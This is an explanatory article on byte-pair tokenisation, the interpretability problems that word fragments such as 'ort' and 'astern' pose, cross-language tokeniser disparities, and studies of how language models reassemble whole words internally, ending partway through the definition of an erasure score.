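# Why word fragments are hard to interpret in language models, and what this means for transparency

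## How text becomes tokens, and why many are not words

A language model is a computer program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are character strings from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Developers create this list before training. Many tokens are ordinary words, but many others, such as "ort" or "astern", usually appear as parts of longer words. A token is a fragment when it is only part of the word it occurs in.

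Word fragments make it harder to work out how a model arrives at its output. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from what goes on inside it, mostly proceeds token by token. For example, a method might score each input token for its importance, or examine the numbers the model holds at each token's position. A person can make sense of the result if the token is "Paris", but probably not if it is "ort". This difficulty doesn't show that the model itself is opaque, because a model could take in and put out fragments that mean nothing to a person and still work internally with whole words. There is evidence that models do rebuild words from their fragments.

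The fragments come from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It follows a short, fully public procedure.

### Why neither words nor letters

At each step a language model computes a score for every item in its vocabulary, so a larger vocabulary takes more memory and time. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, report that the translation models of their day were usually limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. Languages have no such limit, because people coin names, inflect verbs and, in German, join nouns into words like *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage*, a sewage treatment plant. When a word is not in the vocabulary, a system that works in whole words can only write a placeholder for "unknown" or fall back on a separate dictionary.

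A larger word list does not solve the problem. Sennrich and colleagues tested a word-level system with an output vocabulary of 500,000 German words. They scored its translations from 0 to 100 by how well the individual words matched a human reference. The system that wrote placeholders for words outside its list scored 20.4 on rare words and 0 on words absent from its training text.

Using single letters as tokens removes the problem, since any word is a string of letters. But the same sentence then takes several times as many steps, the computation grows at least in proportion, and information has to travel further from one end of the sentence to the other. Sennrich and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that single characters performed poorly.

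So they compromised by keeping common words whole and splitting rare words into pieces. They had a linguistic reason to expect this to work. Of 100 rare words in their German training text, 56 were compounds, 21 were names, 6 were loanwords and 5 were built with a transparent ending, like "sweetish". A competent translator could often work out such a word from its parts without having seen it before. But this is an argument for splitting words into meaningful parts, and the method they adopted does not look for those. They acknowledge in a footnote that "not every segmentation we produce is transparent." They also considered methods that follow the structure of words more closely, including hyphenation rules and Morfessor, a program that searches for morphemes, the smallest meaningful units of a word. These shrank the vocabulary only moderately and still left some words unknown.

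Splitting words into fragments improved translation, though by less than the method's later dominance might suggest. On rare words, the best subword system scored 41.8, against 36.8 for a word-level system with a back-off dictionary. On German words absent from the training data, the dictionary system scored slightly higher, 36.8 to 33.6.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

The method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Gage's version repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of adjacent bytes in a file with an unused byte. Sennrich and colleagues applied the idea to the letters within words.

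The procedure starts with a list of the words in a text and how often each occurs. It splits each word into single characters and adds an end-of-word mark, shown here as "·". Then it counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair occurs, and counts again. The developer chooses the number of merges in advance. The final vocabulary consists of the original characters plus one new symbol for each merge.

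The paper's own toy text has four words: "low" (5 times), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The pair e+s occurs in "newest" and in "widest", which makes 6 + 3 = 9. The pairs s+t and t+· also occur nine times, and in a tie the published code takes the pair it met first. Working through the counts gives these ten merges:

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
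| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

By now "low" and "newest" are single tokens, "widest" is wi + d + est·, and "lower" is still low + e + r + ·. The vocabulary has 21 items: ten letters, the end mark and ten merged symbols.

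The order of merges matters a good deal because each merge can change the counts of other pairs. Before the first merge, w+e was nearly the most frequent pair in the text, with a count of 8. After e was merged with s in "newest", the count of w+e dropped to 2, too low for it to be merged next.

To split a word that was not in the text, the tokeniser writes it out in characters and replays the merges in the order in which it learned them. "Lowest" becomes low + est·. This split matches the stem and superlative ending, but the procedure has not learned anything about English grammar. The same ten merges split "slow" into s + low· and "west" into w + est·, where "low" and "est" contribute nothing to the meaning. The comparative ending "-er" is as meaningful as "-est", but it is not in the vocabulary because e+r occurs only twice. More merges would not add it. The eleventh and twelfth complete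 "widest", and the thirteenth creates "lowe".

BPE selects strings for its vocabulary by frequency alone, without checking whether they mean anything. Many are still meaningful, because speakers reuse stems and endings, which makes those strings frequent.

Some tokens are only steps towards longer tokens. In the toy example, 12 of the 21 items, including "es" and "ne", no longer occur anywhere in the text once the merging is over. The real vocabulary that Sennrich and colleagues built also contained such a token, "safeguar", which in their training text had only ever been a step towards "safeguard".

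### What ends up in the vocabulary

Vocabularies for large models are built from far more text, through many thousands of merges. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) lists about 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama-2 models, released in 2023, and about 128,000 for their successor, Llama-3. A primer from the University of New Mexico lists 100,277 for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-5.

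Many of these tokens are whole words. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "_fish", where the underscore stands for the space before the word. (Llama's tokeniser marks where a word begins, whereas the toy version marks where it ends.) Other tokens are parts of words whose function any reader of English can recognise. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "directing", which Llama-2's tokeniser splits into "direct" and "ing".

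Then there are splits that follow no boundary of meaning. Llama-2's tokeniser cuts "northeastern" into four:

_n | ort | he | astern

Feucht and colleagues point out that none of these four tokens matches "north" or "east". Two of them, "he" and "astern", happen to be English words, which makes them misleading. A reader who saw "astern" in a list of important tokens might well think of ships. "Patrolling" is similarly split into "pat" and "rolling". A single word can also contain both sensible and arbitrary pieces, as in the split of "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which Kaplan and colleagues use as an illustration.

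Nobody can label each token in a vocabulary as a word or a fragment, because the same token can be either, depending on where it occurs. For example, "rolling" is a whole word in "a rolling stone" and an arbitrary fragment in "patrolling".

Small changes in spelling can also change how a word is split. Llama-2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens, "_Hawai" and "i", but splits "hawaii" into four, "_ha", "w", "ai" and "i". The two versions share only the final "i", though a person would hardly notice the difference between them. Typing errors have much the same effect, because a misspelt word is rarely frequent enough to have its own token.

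Some tokens are smaller than a character. Computers store text as bytes, and under the usual standard, UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Greek or Cyrillic letter two, an Ethiopic letter three and most emoji four. Many current tokenisers run BPE on bytes instead of characters, so 256 basic symbols are enough to write any text. If the bytes of a character did not occur together often enough for BPE to merge them, the character stays split across tokens. According to the University of New Mexico primer, an uncommon character takes two or three tokens. Unlike a fragment such as "astern", which has readable letters, a token like this has no printable form, and software typically displays a question mark or an empty box in its place.

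### One text, many possible splits

A tokeniser always splits the same text in the same way, although its vocabulary would allow other splits. In the toy vocabulary, "low" can be written as l + o + w, lo + w or low, and "est·" can be written as e + s + t + ·, es + t + ·, est + · or est·. No token spans the boundary between these two parts, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to write "lowest". The tokeniser produces only one of them, low + est·, which is called the canonical tokenisation.

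The other eleven token sequences are also valid input. All twelve produce the same string when joined, so a person reading the text on a screen could not tell them apart, but the model receives a different sequence in each case. It was trained on text in canonical form and rarely, if ever, on the alternatives.

Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and fed them to models in pieces, as "ca" and "ts". This artificial split lets researchers compare how a model processes the pieces with how it processes the whole word. They can't make that comparison in Llama-2 for a word such as "northeastern", which has no single token. Results from artificial splits need some care, because they show how a model processes an unfamiliar division of a common word, whereas in ordinary use it receives familiar divisions of rarer words.

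### How finely different languages are split

Tokenisers tend to split English into fewer tokens than other languages. The Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) has compared the main AI developers' tokenisers on FLORES-200, a set of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages. Because the content is the same in each language, any difference in token count comes from the language and the tokeniser. CLEAR includes academics, companies and nonprofits. *Introducing CLEAR* (LILT, 2026) lists LILT, a translation company, as a founding member, so the coalition has an interest in the results. However, its figures are simple counts that anyone with access to the tokenisers could check.

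The main measure is the ratio of the token count of the most finely split language to that of the least finely split. Infobae's *Usar IA en ciertos idiomas cuesta hasta 17 veces más* (2026) reports that this ratio is between 1.5 and 3.1 for nearly all models among the 20 languages with the largest presence on the web. Across all 200 languages, it ranges from 2.7 to 17, depending on the model.

| Tokeniser | Ratio across about 200 languages |
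|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (Meta's translation model) | 2.7 |
| Gemini and Gemma (Google) | 5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 9.3 |
| Llama, fourth generation (Meta) | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 (Alibaba) | 13.1 |
| GPT-5 and gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 13.8 |

These ratios depend only on the two languages at the extremes, and a different measure gives a different ranking. GPT-5 comes last in the table, but it comes first if we count the languages that need less than twice as many tokens as the language that needs the fewest. With its tokeniser, 78% of languages fall within that limit, though a few need far more tokens. The ratio also doesn't always fall in newer models. Llama's fell from 14.8 to 9.5 between its third and fourth generations, while Qwen's rose from 10.5 to 13.1 between versions 3 and 3.6.

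The script matters more than the size of the language. Asturian has few speakers and no data in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles other Romance languages, so it benefits from merges that BPE learned from them. Burmese, Tibetan, Khmer and Lao do worst, along with languages written in the Tifinagh and Ol Chiki scripts. The gap also affects large populations, including speakers of Bengali and Urdu, whom the study puts at 266 million and 288 million. Differences in text length don't explain the gap, since Shan, the language with the longest text in the set, uses only 42% more characters than English.

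Giving every language a fair share of the training text and the vocabulary would not quite close the gap. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* covers about 7,000 single-language tokenisers across 97 languages. Even when the amount of data, its content and the vocabulary size were held equal, the number of tokens for the same text varied widely between languages. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) compared 24 tokenisers from the major families of language models on 15 languages and also reported stark disparities.

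Most coverage of these figures is about money, since providers charge by the token, but they also matter for interpretation. CLEAR's example sentence, "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak", has eleven words. GPT-5's tokeniser turns it into 13 tokens, so someone who inspects the model token by token is mostly looking at words. The Malayalam version takes 26 tokens. The Amharic version takes 78, two for each letter of the Ethiopic script, so hardly any token is as large as a single letter. Yet most of what researchers know about how models handle fragments comes from English. Feucht and colleagues, for example, restricted their analysis to English words and name this as a limitation.

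### What the model does with tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a few standard parts. This section uses the word "northeastern" in Llama-2-7B, a small member of the Llama-2 family, to introduce these parts.

The tokeniser converts the word to four numbers, the positions of "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern" in the vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up the token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers set during training. The token "astern" always starts from the same embedding, whether the text is about ships or the northeastern United States. The input doesn't include the letters, so whatever a model has learned about the spelling of "astern" it must have learned indirectly in training.

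From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each layer adds something to each running vector. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is, apart from some rescaling,

x + (output of attention) + (output of the feed-forward layer).

Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "astern", it computes a weight for each position up to and including that one, then adds information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Information can pass from "_n", "ort" and "he" to "astern", but not from a later fragment to an earlier one. The last fragment is therefore the first place where the model has the complete word available, so a good deal of research on fragments focuses on that position.

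The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It passes the vector that attention has just updated through a large set of learned weights and adds the result to the stream. These weights appear to hold much of what a model has memorised, and Kaplan and colleagues build on earlier research that treats them as a kind of look-up memory.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. This step, called the unembedding, gives each of the 32,000 tokens a score. A standard formula then gives a token v with score s(v) the probability exp(s(v)) divided by the sum of exp(s(w)) over all tokens w. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Llama-2 goes through this process four times to write "northeastern" in its canonical form. After "_n",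 it has to divide probability between "ort" and every other token that might follow an "n" at the start of a word.

Researchers study the intermediate vectors in several ways. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the vectors at a given layer, such as which token came just before. In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one run of the model into another to find out what that vector causes. A lens translates a vector into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, often by applying the unembedding before the last layer. Its output can therefore contain only tokens from the tokeniser's vocabulary, including fragments such as "ort" and "astern".

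## Whether a fragment has a meaning of its own

People who inspect a model token by token keep meeting strings like "ort" and "astern", and a common complaint is that these strings mean nothing. The complaint rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a single token states, in terms a person understands, what that token contributes to the model's output.
2. So the contribution has to be stable enough to state.
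3. What an arbitrary fragment contributes depends almost wholly on the tokens next to it.
4. So an explanation of the fragment alone is either empty or really about the whole word.

Premise 1 is a definition. Premise 2 is plausible if we want reusable explanations, so that someone who learns what a token contributes in one sentence knows roughly what to expect in the next. It is less plausible if we want to explain a single output, because then we only need to describe what the token did in that case. But even then, we would naturally explain "astern" in a sentence about northeastern Ohio by saying that it completes the word "northeastern", which is a statement about the word.

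Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it more than on the other premises. Feucht and colleagues support a version of it on their project page, writing that a word's meaning "often has nothing to do with its constituent tokens". They compare fragments to the words in an idiom. Nobody could work out what "break a leg" means from "break" and "leg", and they argue that the same is true of "patrolling" and its tokens "pat" and "rolling". The comparison also suggests that whole words can have the same problem as fragments. "Leg" is an ordinary word, but it is as little help in understanding this idiom as "astern" is in understanding "northeastern". In both cases the token is only part of the unit that has the meaning.

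### Three questions about the same fragment

Someone who asks whether a fragment has a meaning could be asking any of these questions:

- What does the string mean to a reader?
- What does the token's embedding encode?
- What does the token do in a given context?

A fragment's meaning as a separate word can be unrelated to the meaning of a longer word that contains it. *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* (Haslett and Cai, 2025) gives the example of *lapin*, the French word for rabbit, which GPT-4's tokeniser splits into "lap" and "in". The token "lap" has a single fixed embedding vector, which the model uses both for the English word and for the first part of *lapin*. In a French sentence about rabbits, the English meaning of "lap" is irrelevant.

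The complaint about fragments is usually that a reader can't tell what they mean, because a person looking at a list of important tokens sees only strings. Premise 3 is about what the token does in context. Many experiments measure the token's embedding, which is easier to study because it is the same in every context. Evidence about one of these three things doesn't settle questions about the other two.

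### How uncertain the word remains

One way to test premise 3 is to measure how uncertain the word still is when we know only the token. Take every place where a token t occurs in a large text, and let p(w | t) be the share of those places where it belongs to the word w. The uncertainty is the entropy

H(W | t) = −Σ p(w | t) log₂ p(w | t),

where the sum runs over all words that contain the token. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

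Here is an example with invented counts. A fragment occurs 100 times, 25 times in each of four words. Each word adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. A person who sees only the fragment has a one-in-four chance of guessing the word. Another token, "rolling", is a word by itself in 95 cases out of 100 and part of "patrolling" in the other 5. Its entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.29 bits, and a person who always reads it as "rolling" is right 95% of the time.

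These results match intuition, but "ing" is a problem for the measure. If "ing" occurred equally often in 1,024 different verbs, its entropy would be 10 bits, five times that of the four-word fragment. Yet "ing" adds the same meaning to "talk" as it does to "walk", and a person can describe that meaning in one sentence and apply it to a verb they have never seen. So high entropy doesn't prove that a token lacks meaning.

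Low entropy doesn't prove that a token has a meaning of its own. The fragment "appiness", from the split of "unhappiness", can hardly occur in anything except "happiness" and its relatives, so it identifies the word much as the last few digits can identify a phone number. Explaining the fragment as "happiness" would be right, but the explanation would describe the whole word rather than the fragment.

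Entropy fails here because it ignores how similar words are. We need to know whether the words that share a token also have related meanings.

### Whether words that share a token are alike

Haslett and Cai tested this in 41 languages, using the tokenisers of three OpenAI models: GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each language and tokeniser, they drew 100,000 pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", which both start with GPT-4's token "bat". They compared these with random pairs, such as "baton" and "dog", and with pairs that share a string as long as a typical token, such as "baton" and "glutton". They included the last group because words with letters in common are more likely to be related anyway. They scored similarity of meaning with two older sets of word vectors, FastText and word2vec, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts.

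With all three tokenisers, words that shared a token were more similar than words in either comparison group. In Tagalog with GPT-4's tokeniser, average similarity was 0.201 for pairs with a shared token, 0.178 for length-matched pairs and 0.135 for random pairs. About two thirds of the gain over random pairs therefore comes with any shared string of that length, and the tokeniser's choice of string accounts for the rest. Across the 40 languages other than English, pairs with a shared token were on average about 12% more similar than length-matched pairs when measured with FastText and 8% with word2vec.

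This is good evidence against the claim that fragments in general are arbitrary. But the effect is modest, and it is an average over all shared tokens, including proper stems and endings, so many tokens could still be like "ort".

Part of the effect comes from morphemes such as stems and endings, although the tokens often don't look like them. Among pairs that shared both a token and a morpheme, the token and morpheme had the same form in 21% of cases with GPT-2's tokeniser, 32% with GPT-4's and 42% with GPT-4o's. For example, GPT-4 splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings". Dictionaries don't list "enc" as a word part, but it also begins "encoders" and "encodified", so it carries a hint of their common meaning. Even pairs with no morpheme in common were more alike than the comparison pairs. Haslett and Cai suggest that tokens also reflect historical relationships, like the one between "purse"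 and "bursary". However, they identified morphemes with a program that makes mistakes, so some of these pairs may share a morpheme it missed.

GPT-4's tokens were more informative than length-matched strings only in languages that use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. In the Arabic sample, 63% of the 36,337 words start with the same byte, so a token made up of a space and that byte gives very little information about the word. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary removed most of this gap between scripts. With its tokeniser, shared tokens were more informative than length-matched strings in every language tested except Greek and Japanese, as measured with FastText. With word2vec, Chinese and Korean were also exceptions.

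### What models do with "ing" and "pering"

These similarity scores describe text and tokenisers, but don't show whether a language model uses the pattern. In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) tested this by giving models five words and asking which was unlike the other four. One English set was "fermenting", "professing", "captioning", "enveloping" and "whimpering". All five have the same grammatical ending, but in GPT-4's tokeniser the first four end in the token "ing", whereas "whimpering" ends in the token "pering".

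If this difference had no effect on the models, they would pick "whimpering" about 20% of the time, by chance. Across 12 European languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the odd final token 34% of the time, and Llama 3.1 picked it 26% of the time. When the fifth word had the same final token as the rest, all three models picked it close to 20% of the time. The effect was statistically significant for all three models in English, so plentiful training data had not removed it.

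When the fifth word had a different grammatical ending, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90% of the time and Llama 3.1 about 60%. Grammar therefore mattered far more than how the word was tokenised. The models mostly recognise the ending "-ing" even inside a longer token such as "pering", but the token still has some influence. This complicates premise 3, because it suggests that a badly cut fragment can contribute something consistent across words. It also complicates the easy case of "ing", because the token and the ending are different things. Explaining the token "ing" as the mark of a participle would miss every participle whose last token is "pering" or "rolling".

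Most Chinese characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" and "stem", for example, both contain the "grass" radical. The UTF-8 standard orders characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often start with the same bytes, and therefore the same token. In Haslett's experiments, two characters that began with the same GPT-4 token shared a radical about 70% of the time, compared with about 2% for two characters chosen at random. Such a token is therefore a fairly good guide to meaning, even though it is unprintable and so means nothing to a reader.

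GPT-4 appears to use this guide. Haslett asked it whether pairs of characters contained the same radical. For pairs that did, smaller and less readable tokens went with better answers. GPT-4 gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.986 when each character was split into three single-byte tokens, but only 0.219 when each character was a single token. The two groups contain different characters, and those with their own token are generally more common, so token length may not be the only cause.

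Haslett tested words and characters in isolation, and he expects misleading tokens to matter less in full sentences. He leaves open whether the fragments influence the model each time it processes a word or skewed its representation of the word during training. The models he tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

### What the embedding of a fragment encodes

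An embedding is fixed, so whatever it encodes is stable in the sense premise 2 requires. The best-studied example is spelling. Researchers have found that embeddings contain a good deal of information about a token's letters, even though the letters are not in the input.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone, then tested it on tokens it had not seen. According to Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, the probe spelled 30% of these tokens correctly for two of the models, GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa-large. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, gave a probe the easier task of deciding whether a token contained a given letter. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, they reported a score of 93.7 out of 100, where chance is about 50.

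That figure now looks too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that it seems to apply only to the letter z, and that the average over the alphabet is lower. They also found that a probe can do fairly well on the test just by detecting length, because a long token is more likely than a short one to contain any given letter. When they matched examples for length, accuracy was 84.0% for GPT-J and 75.5% for GPT-2. In a small model they trained themselves, accuracy was 80.4% for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% for tokens of seven or more.

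Some of this information about spelling comes from grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. An embedding that encodes that a word is an adverb therefore also indicates that the word probably contains a "y".

Sato and Sasano traced another source by training a small model on text cut into three-letter pieces, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". The probe scored 50.1%, no better than chance, on pieces at the start of a word, and 80.3% on pieces inside a word. They attribute the gap to English spelling rules, which limit the letters that can follow the previous piece. If they are right, the embedding of a piece like "erp" holds stable information about its letters, but that information comes from the pieces that usually precede it.

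Ordinary BPE tokens also reflect how the tokeniser works. With BPE, the probe scored 75.3% even on short tokens at the start of a word. Sato and Sasano attribute this to the merge rules, which determine where words are cut and so which tokens appear side by side. When they replaced the letters of the training text with random ones, the probe still scored 58.2% with a BPE tokeniser, compared with 50.0% when each word was a single token. These experiments used one small model and English text, so the balance of causes could differ in a large model.

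The embedding doesn't show everything a model can do with a token, either. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) asked four models of about seven billion parameters to spell tokens of at least five letters, including fragments such as "somew" and "immedi". Llama-3-8B spelled 94.4% of them correctly. But when they probed the embeddings, they could recover the first letter more than 80% of the time in only three of the four models, and later letters less and less often. In the layers above, probe accuracy rose sharply partway through, about 45% of the way up in Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the model rebuilds the spelling as it runs. These layer probes read the position from which the model is about to write the next letter, so their success near the top partly reflects the model preparing its output. Even so, the model could spell more than they could read from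 its embeddings.

A developer could remove the need for this guesswork by building the spelling of every fragment into its embedding. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a design that does this by averaging a token's ordinary embedding with a vector computed from the token's first 16 bytes.

Knowing what a token's embedding encodes about spelling can help explain why a model miscounts letters or misses a rhyme. But even if we were certain that the embedding of "astern" encodes the letters a, s, t, e, r and n, we still wouldn't know what this part of "northeastern" contributes to an answer about the climate of Maine.

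### Objections to the argument

Whole words depend on their neighbours too, so if that dependence were enough to make an explanation uninformative, we could explain hardly any tokens. The usual reply is that fragments depend on their neighbours in a different way. The neighbours of "bank" help us choose from the few meanings it already has, such as a financial institution or the side of a river. The neighbours of "astern" in "northeastern" instead combine with it to form a word whose meaning belongs to all four tokens together.

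I think that reply is right about these two examples, but it doesn't cleanly separate words from fragments, because the argument applies to some tokens more than others. "Leg" in "break a leg" belongs with "astern", and "rolling", which was a whole word 95% of the time in the invented example, is less ambiguous than "bank".

Another objection is that some fragments are meaningful parts of words. Ciaccio and colleagues give the example of "decaffeinify", an invented verb that the Pythia models' tokeniser splits into "dec", "affe", "in" and "ify". The last token is a suffix, and a person can explain what it does. Premise 3 allows for this, since it is only about arbitrary fragments. But anyone who uses the argument then has to say which fragments are arbitrary, and they can't work that out from a list of tokens, because a string like "er" marks a comparison in "faster" but means nothing in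 "corner".

There is evidence that models distinguish real word parts from other strings. Ciaccio and colleagues gave Pythia models a small amount of training on questions such as whether "dis" occurs at the start of "dislike", leaving out cases where the model could answer just by matching tokens. In words built from several parts, the largest model scored 0.91 out of 1 on real parts and 0.81 on meaningless strings. Most of the advantage came from roots in the middle of a word, where the scores were 0.91 and 0.76. Prefixes showed no advantage, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96.

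This result supports the objection only in part. The models recognised meaningful parts of words that the tokeniser had split or merged with other letters. In "decaffeinify", the prefix "de" and the root "caffe" are meaningful parts, but neither is a token. So a model may well work with meaningful parts of words even when the tokens we see don't match them.

The most serious objection is that describing a unit's function may be all there is to describing its meaning. Dictionaries explain "of" by saying how people use it. The distributional hypothesis is the idea that units that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings, and *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) applies it to tokens. On this view, "ort" does have a meaning, which is the pattern of its uses.

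Even if a fragment's use can be described, the description may not be useful to a person. One sentence covers most uses of "ing", but a description of "ort" would be a long list of entries such as "continues 'northeastern' after '_n'", each naming a word. The list could be accurate and even complete, so it would explain something, but it would be about the words rather than the fragment. Even a list isn't possible for tokens that a model hardly saw in training, because the model had little chance to learn a use for them.

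An explanation in terms of words is also only as good as the evidence that the model works with those words. For "northeastern", the evidence would have to show that the model represents the word as a unit, even though its vocabulary has no single token for it.

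## The whole words a model represents beyond its vocabulary

If Llama-2 represents "northeastern" as a unit, the word belongs to its inner lexicon, the set of words and phrases that a model represents as units without having a token for them. Feucht and colleagues call this an implicit vocabulary and include in it names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg".

Kaplan and colleagues use "lexicon" to mean something looser than a list with one entry per word. In their account, a model may combine several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer.

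Evidence that a model has a unit for "northeastern" has to come from its internal vectors. Some vector should identify that word and differ from the vector that a meaningless run of fragments produces, and later layers should use the word's vector. Correct answers about northeastern Ohio wouldn't prove that the unit exists, since the model could in principle work with the four fragments all the way to its output.

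### Telling words from shuffled fragments

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether Llama-2-7B's vectors for words differ from its vectors for non-words. They took 10,000 English words that the tokeniser splits into two, three or four tokens. To make non-words, they shuffled the fragments between words but kept each in a position where it normally occurs, so that "ing" still came at the end. At each layer, they used a probe to classify each test item as a word or non-word, based on the four training vectors most similar to the vector of its last fragment.

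The probe's accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% in layer 13.

This result might only show that the probe detects familiar sequences, since the fragments of a real word often occur together and shuffled fragments don't. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the second-to-last fragment of words with at least three tokens. The fragments up to that point also often occur together, so a detector of familiar sequences should still do well there, but accuracy reached only 61%. I find this fairly convincing evidence that the probe detects more than familiarity, though the last fragment has an advantage because a longer run of fragments also gives more evidence of familiarity.

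The probe mostly erred by classifying some rare or complex words, such as "Unitarianism", as gibberish, and some non-words that look like English, such as "nonwith", as real words. Three other models of similar size, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, showed much the same pattern across layers.

### Reading the word from a single vector

Kaplan and colleagues used artificial splits to test which word a vector represents, which a probe that separates words from non-words doesn't show. They cut each word at random into two to five pieces and gave the model the 100 tokens of text that came before the word, followed by the pieces. Then they compared the last piece's vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a success when the original word's embedding was the closest. For example, if they split "cats" into "ca" and "ts", the vector at "ts" had to be closest to the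 embedding of "cats".

In Llama-2-7B, the success rate passed 80% around layer 15 and then fell, possibly because the model was by then mostly using that position to predict the next token. The match succeeded in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. Counting a match at any layer raises that figure, but a match by luck is unlikely with some 32,000 tokens. The results were only slightly lower when the researchers left out the preceding text, from which the model could have guessed some of the words.

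Typing errors are a harder test because the letters are wrong. Deleting a letter from "development" gives "develoment", which the tokeniser splits into "de", "vel" and "oment". Inserting a letter gives "develfopment", which it splits into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". The last fragment's vector matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best single layer, and in 66% in at least one layer.

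Words outside the vocabulary have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to have the model decode its own vector for each such word. They took the last fragment's vector at some layer and inserted it in place of X in a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The new prompt contained none of the word's fragments, so the model had to produce all of them from that one vector.

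Llama-2-7B reproduced 64% of the words when given vectors from layers 5 to 7. It reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the model itself could use the vectors, even though it had never received such vectors as input in training.

The test cannot distinguish a vector that represents the word as a unit from one that lists its fragments in order, because the model could repeat the word equally well from either.

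### What fades at the end of a word

Feucht and colleagues looked for such a list. They trained probes to recover from a vector the token at the same position, the three before it and the one after, using a separate probe for each layer and each distance. If the last vector of "Star Wars" contains a record of its parts, a probe on "Wars" should recover "Star".

Feucht and colleagues tested the probes on short factual statements about people, places and works, keeping only those the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7B). At most positions, the probes could recover nearby tokens well into the network. But at the last token of a name, they quickly became unable to recover the preceding tokens, or even the last token itself. The researchers call this loss erasure and, on their project page, put it at around layer 10. They also found it at the ends of multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia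 articles and in Llama-3-8B.

When a name is a single token, the token before it belongs to a different word, and the probes could still recover that earlier token nearly every time. So the loss depends on whether the earlier token is part of the same unit, and doesn't happen to names in general.

The names were no rarer in the probes' training data than the other sequences, and the first and middle tokens of names showed a much weaker drop, so too little training on names seems unlikely to be the explanation.

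"Erasure" is a slightly misleading term. These probes are linear, so they can recover only information that a weighted sum of the vector's numbers reveals. Kaplan and colleagues recovered the exact fragments from many last-fragment vectors in the same model, so at least some information about the fragments remains. Together, the two results suggest that the vector stops representing the fragments in the form that ordinary tokens share, but keeps enough information for the model to write the word out again. This is roughly what we would expect if the vector represented the word as a unit, and it makes it less likely that the vector simply lists the fragments.

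### The erasure score

If erasure marks the end of a unit, it should be possible to search a text for units by looking for erasure. Feucht and colleagues built a score for this purpose. It starts from the drop in a probe's confidence between layer 1 and layer 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P₉(t, i)

Here P₁(t, i) is the probability that the layer-1 probe assigns, from the vector at position t, to the correct token at distance i. P₉ is the same for layer 9. Distance 0 is the token at t itself, −1 is the token before it, and −2 is the one before that. A large δ means the token was easy to recover at layer 1 and hard to recover at layer 9.

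For a sequence of n tokens that runs from position p to position q, the score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),

where the sum covers every position t from p to q and the distances −1 and −2. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. The separate term δ(q, 0) rewards a sequence whose last token becomes hard to recover from its own position. Dividing by 1 + 2n, the number of drops counted, makes short and long sequences comparable.

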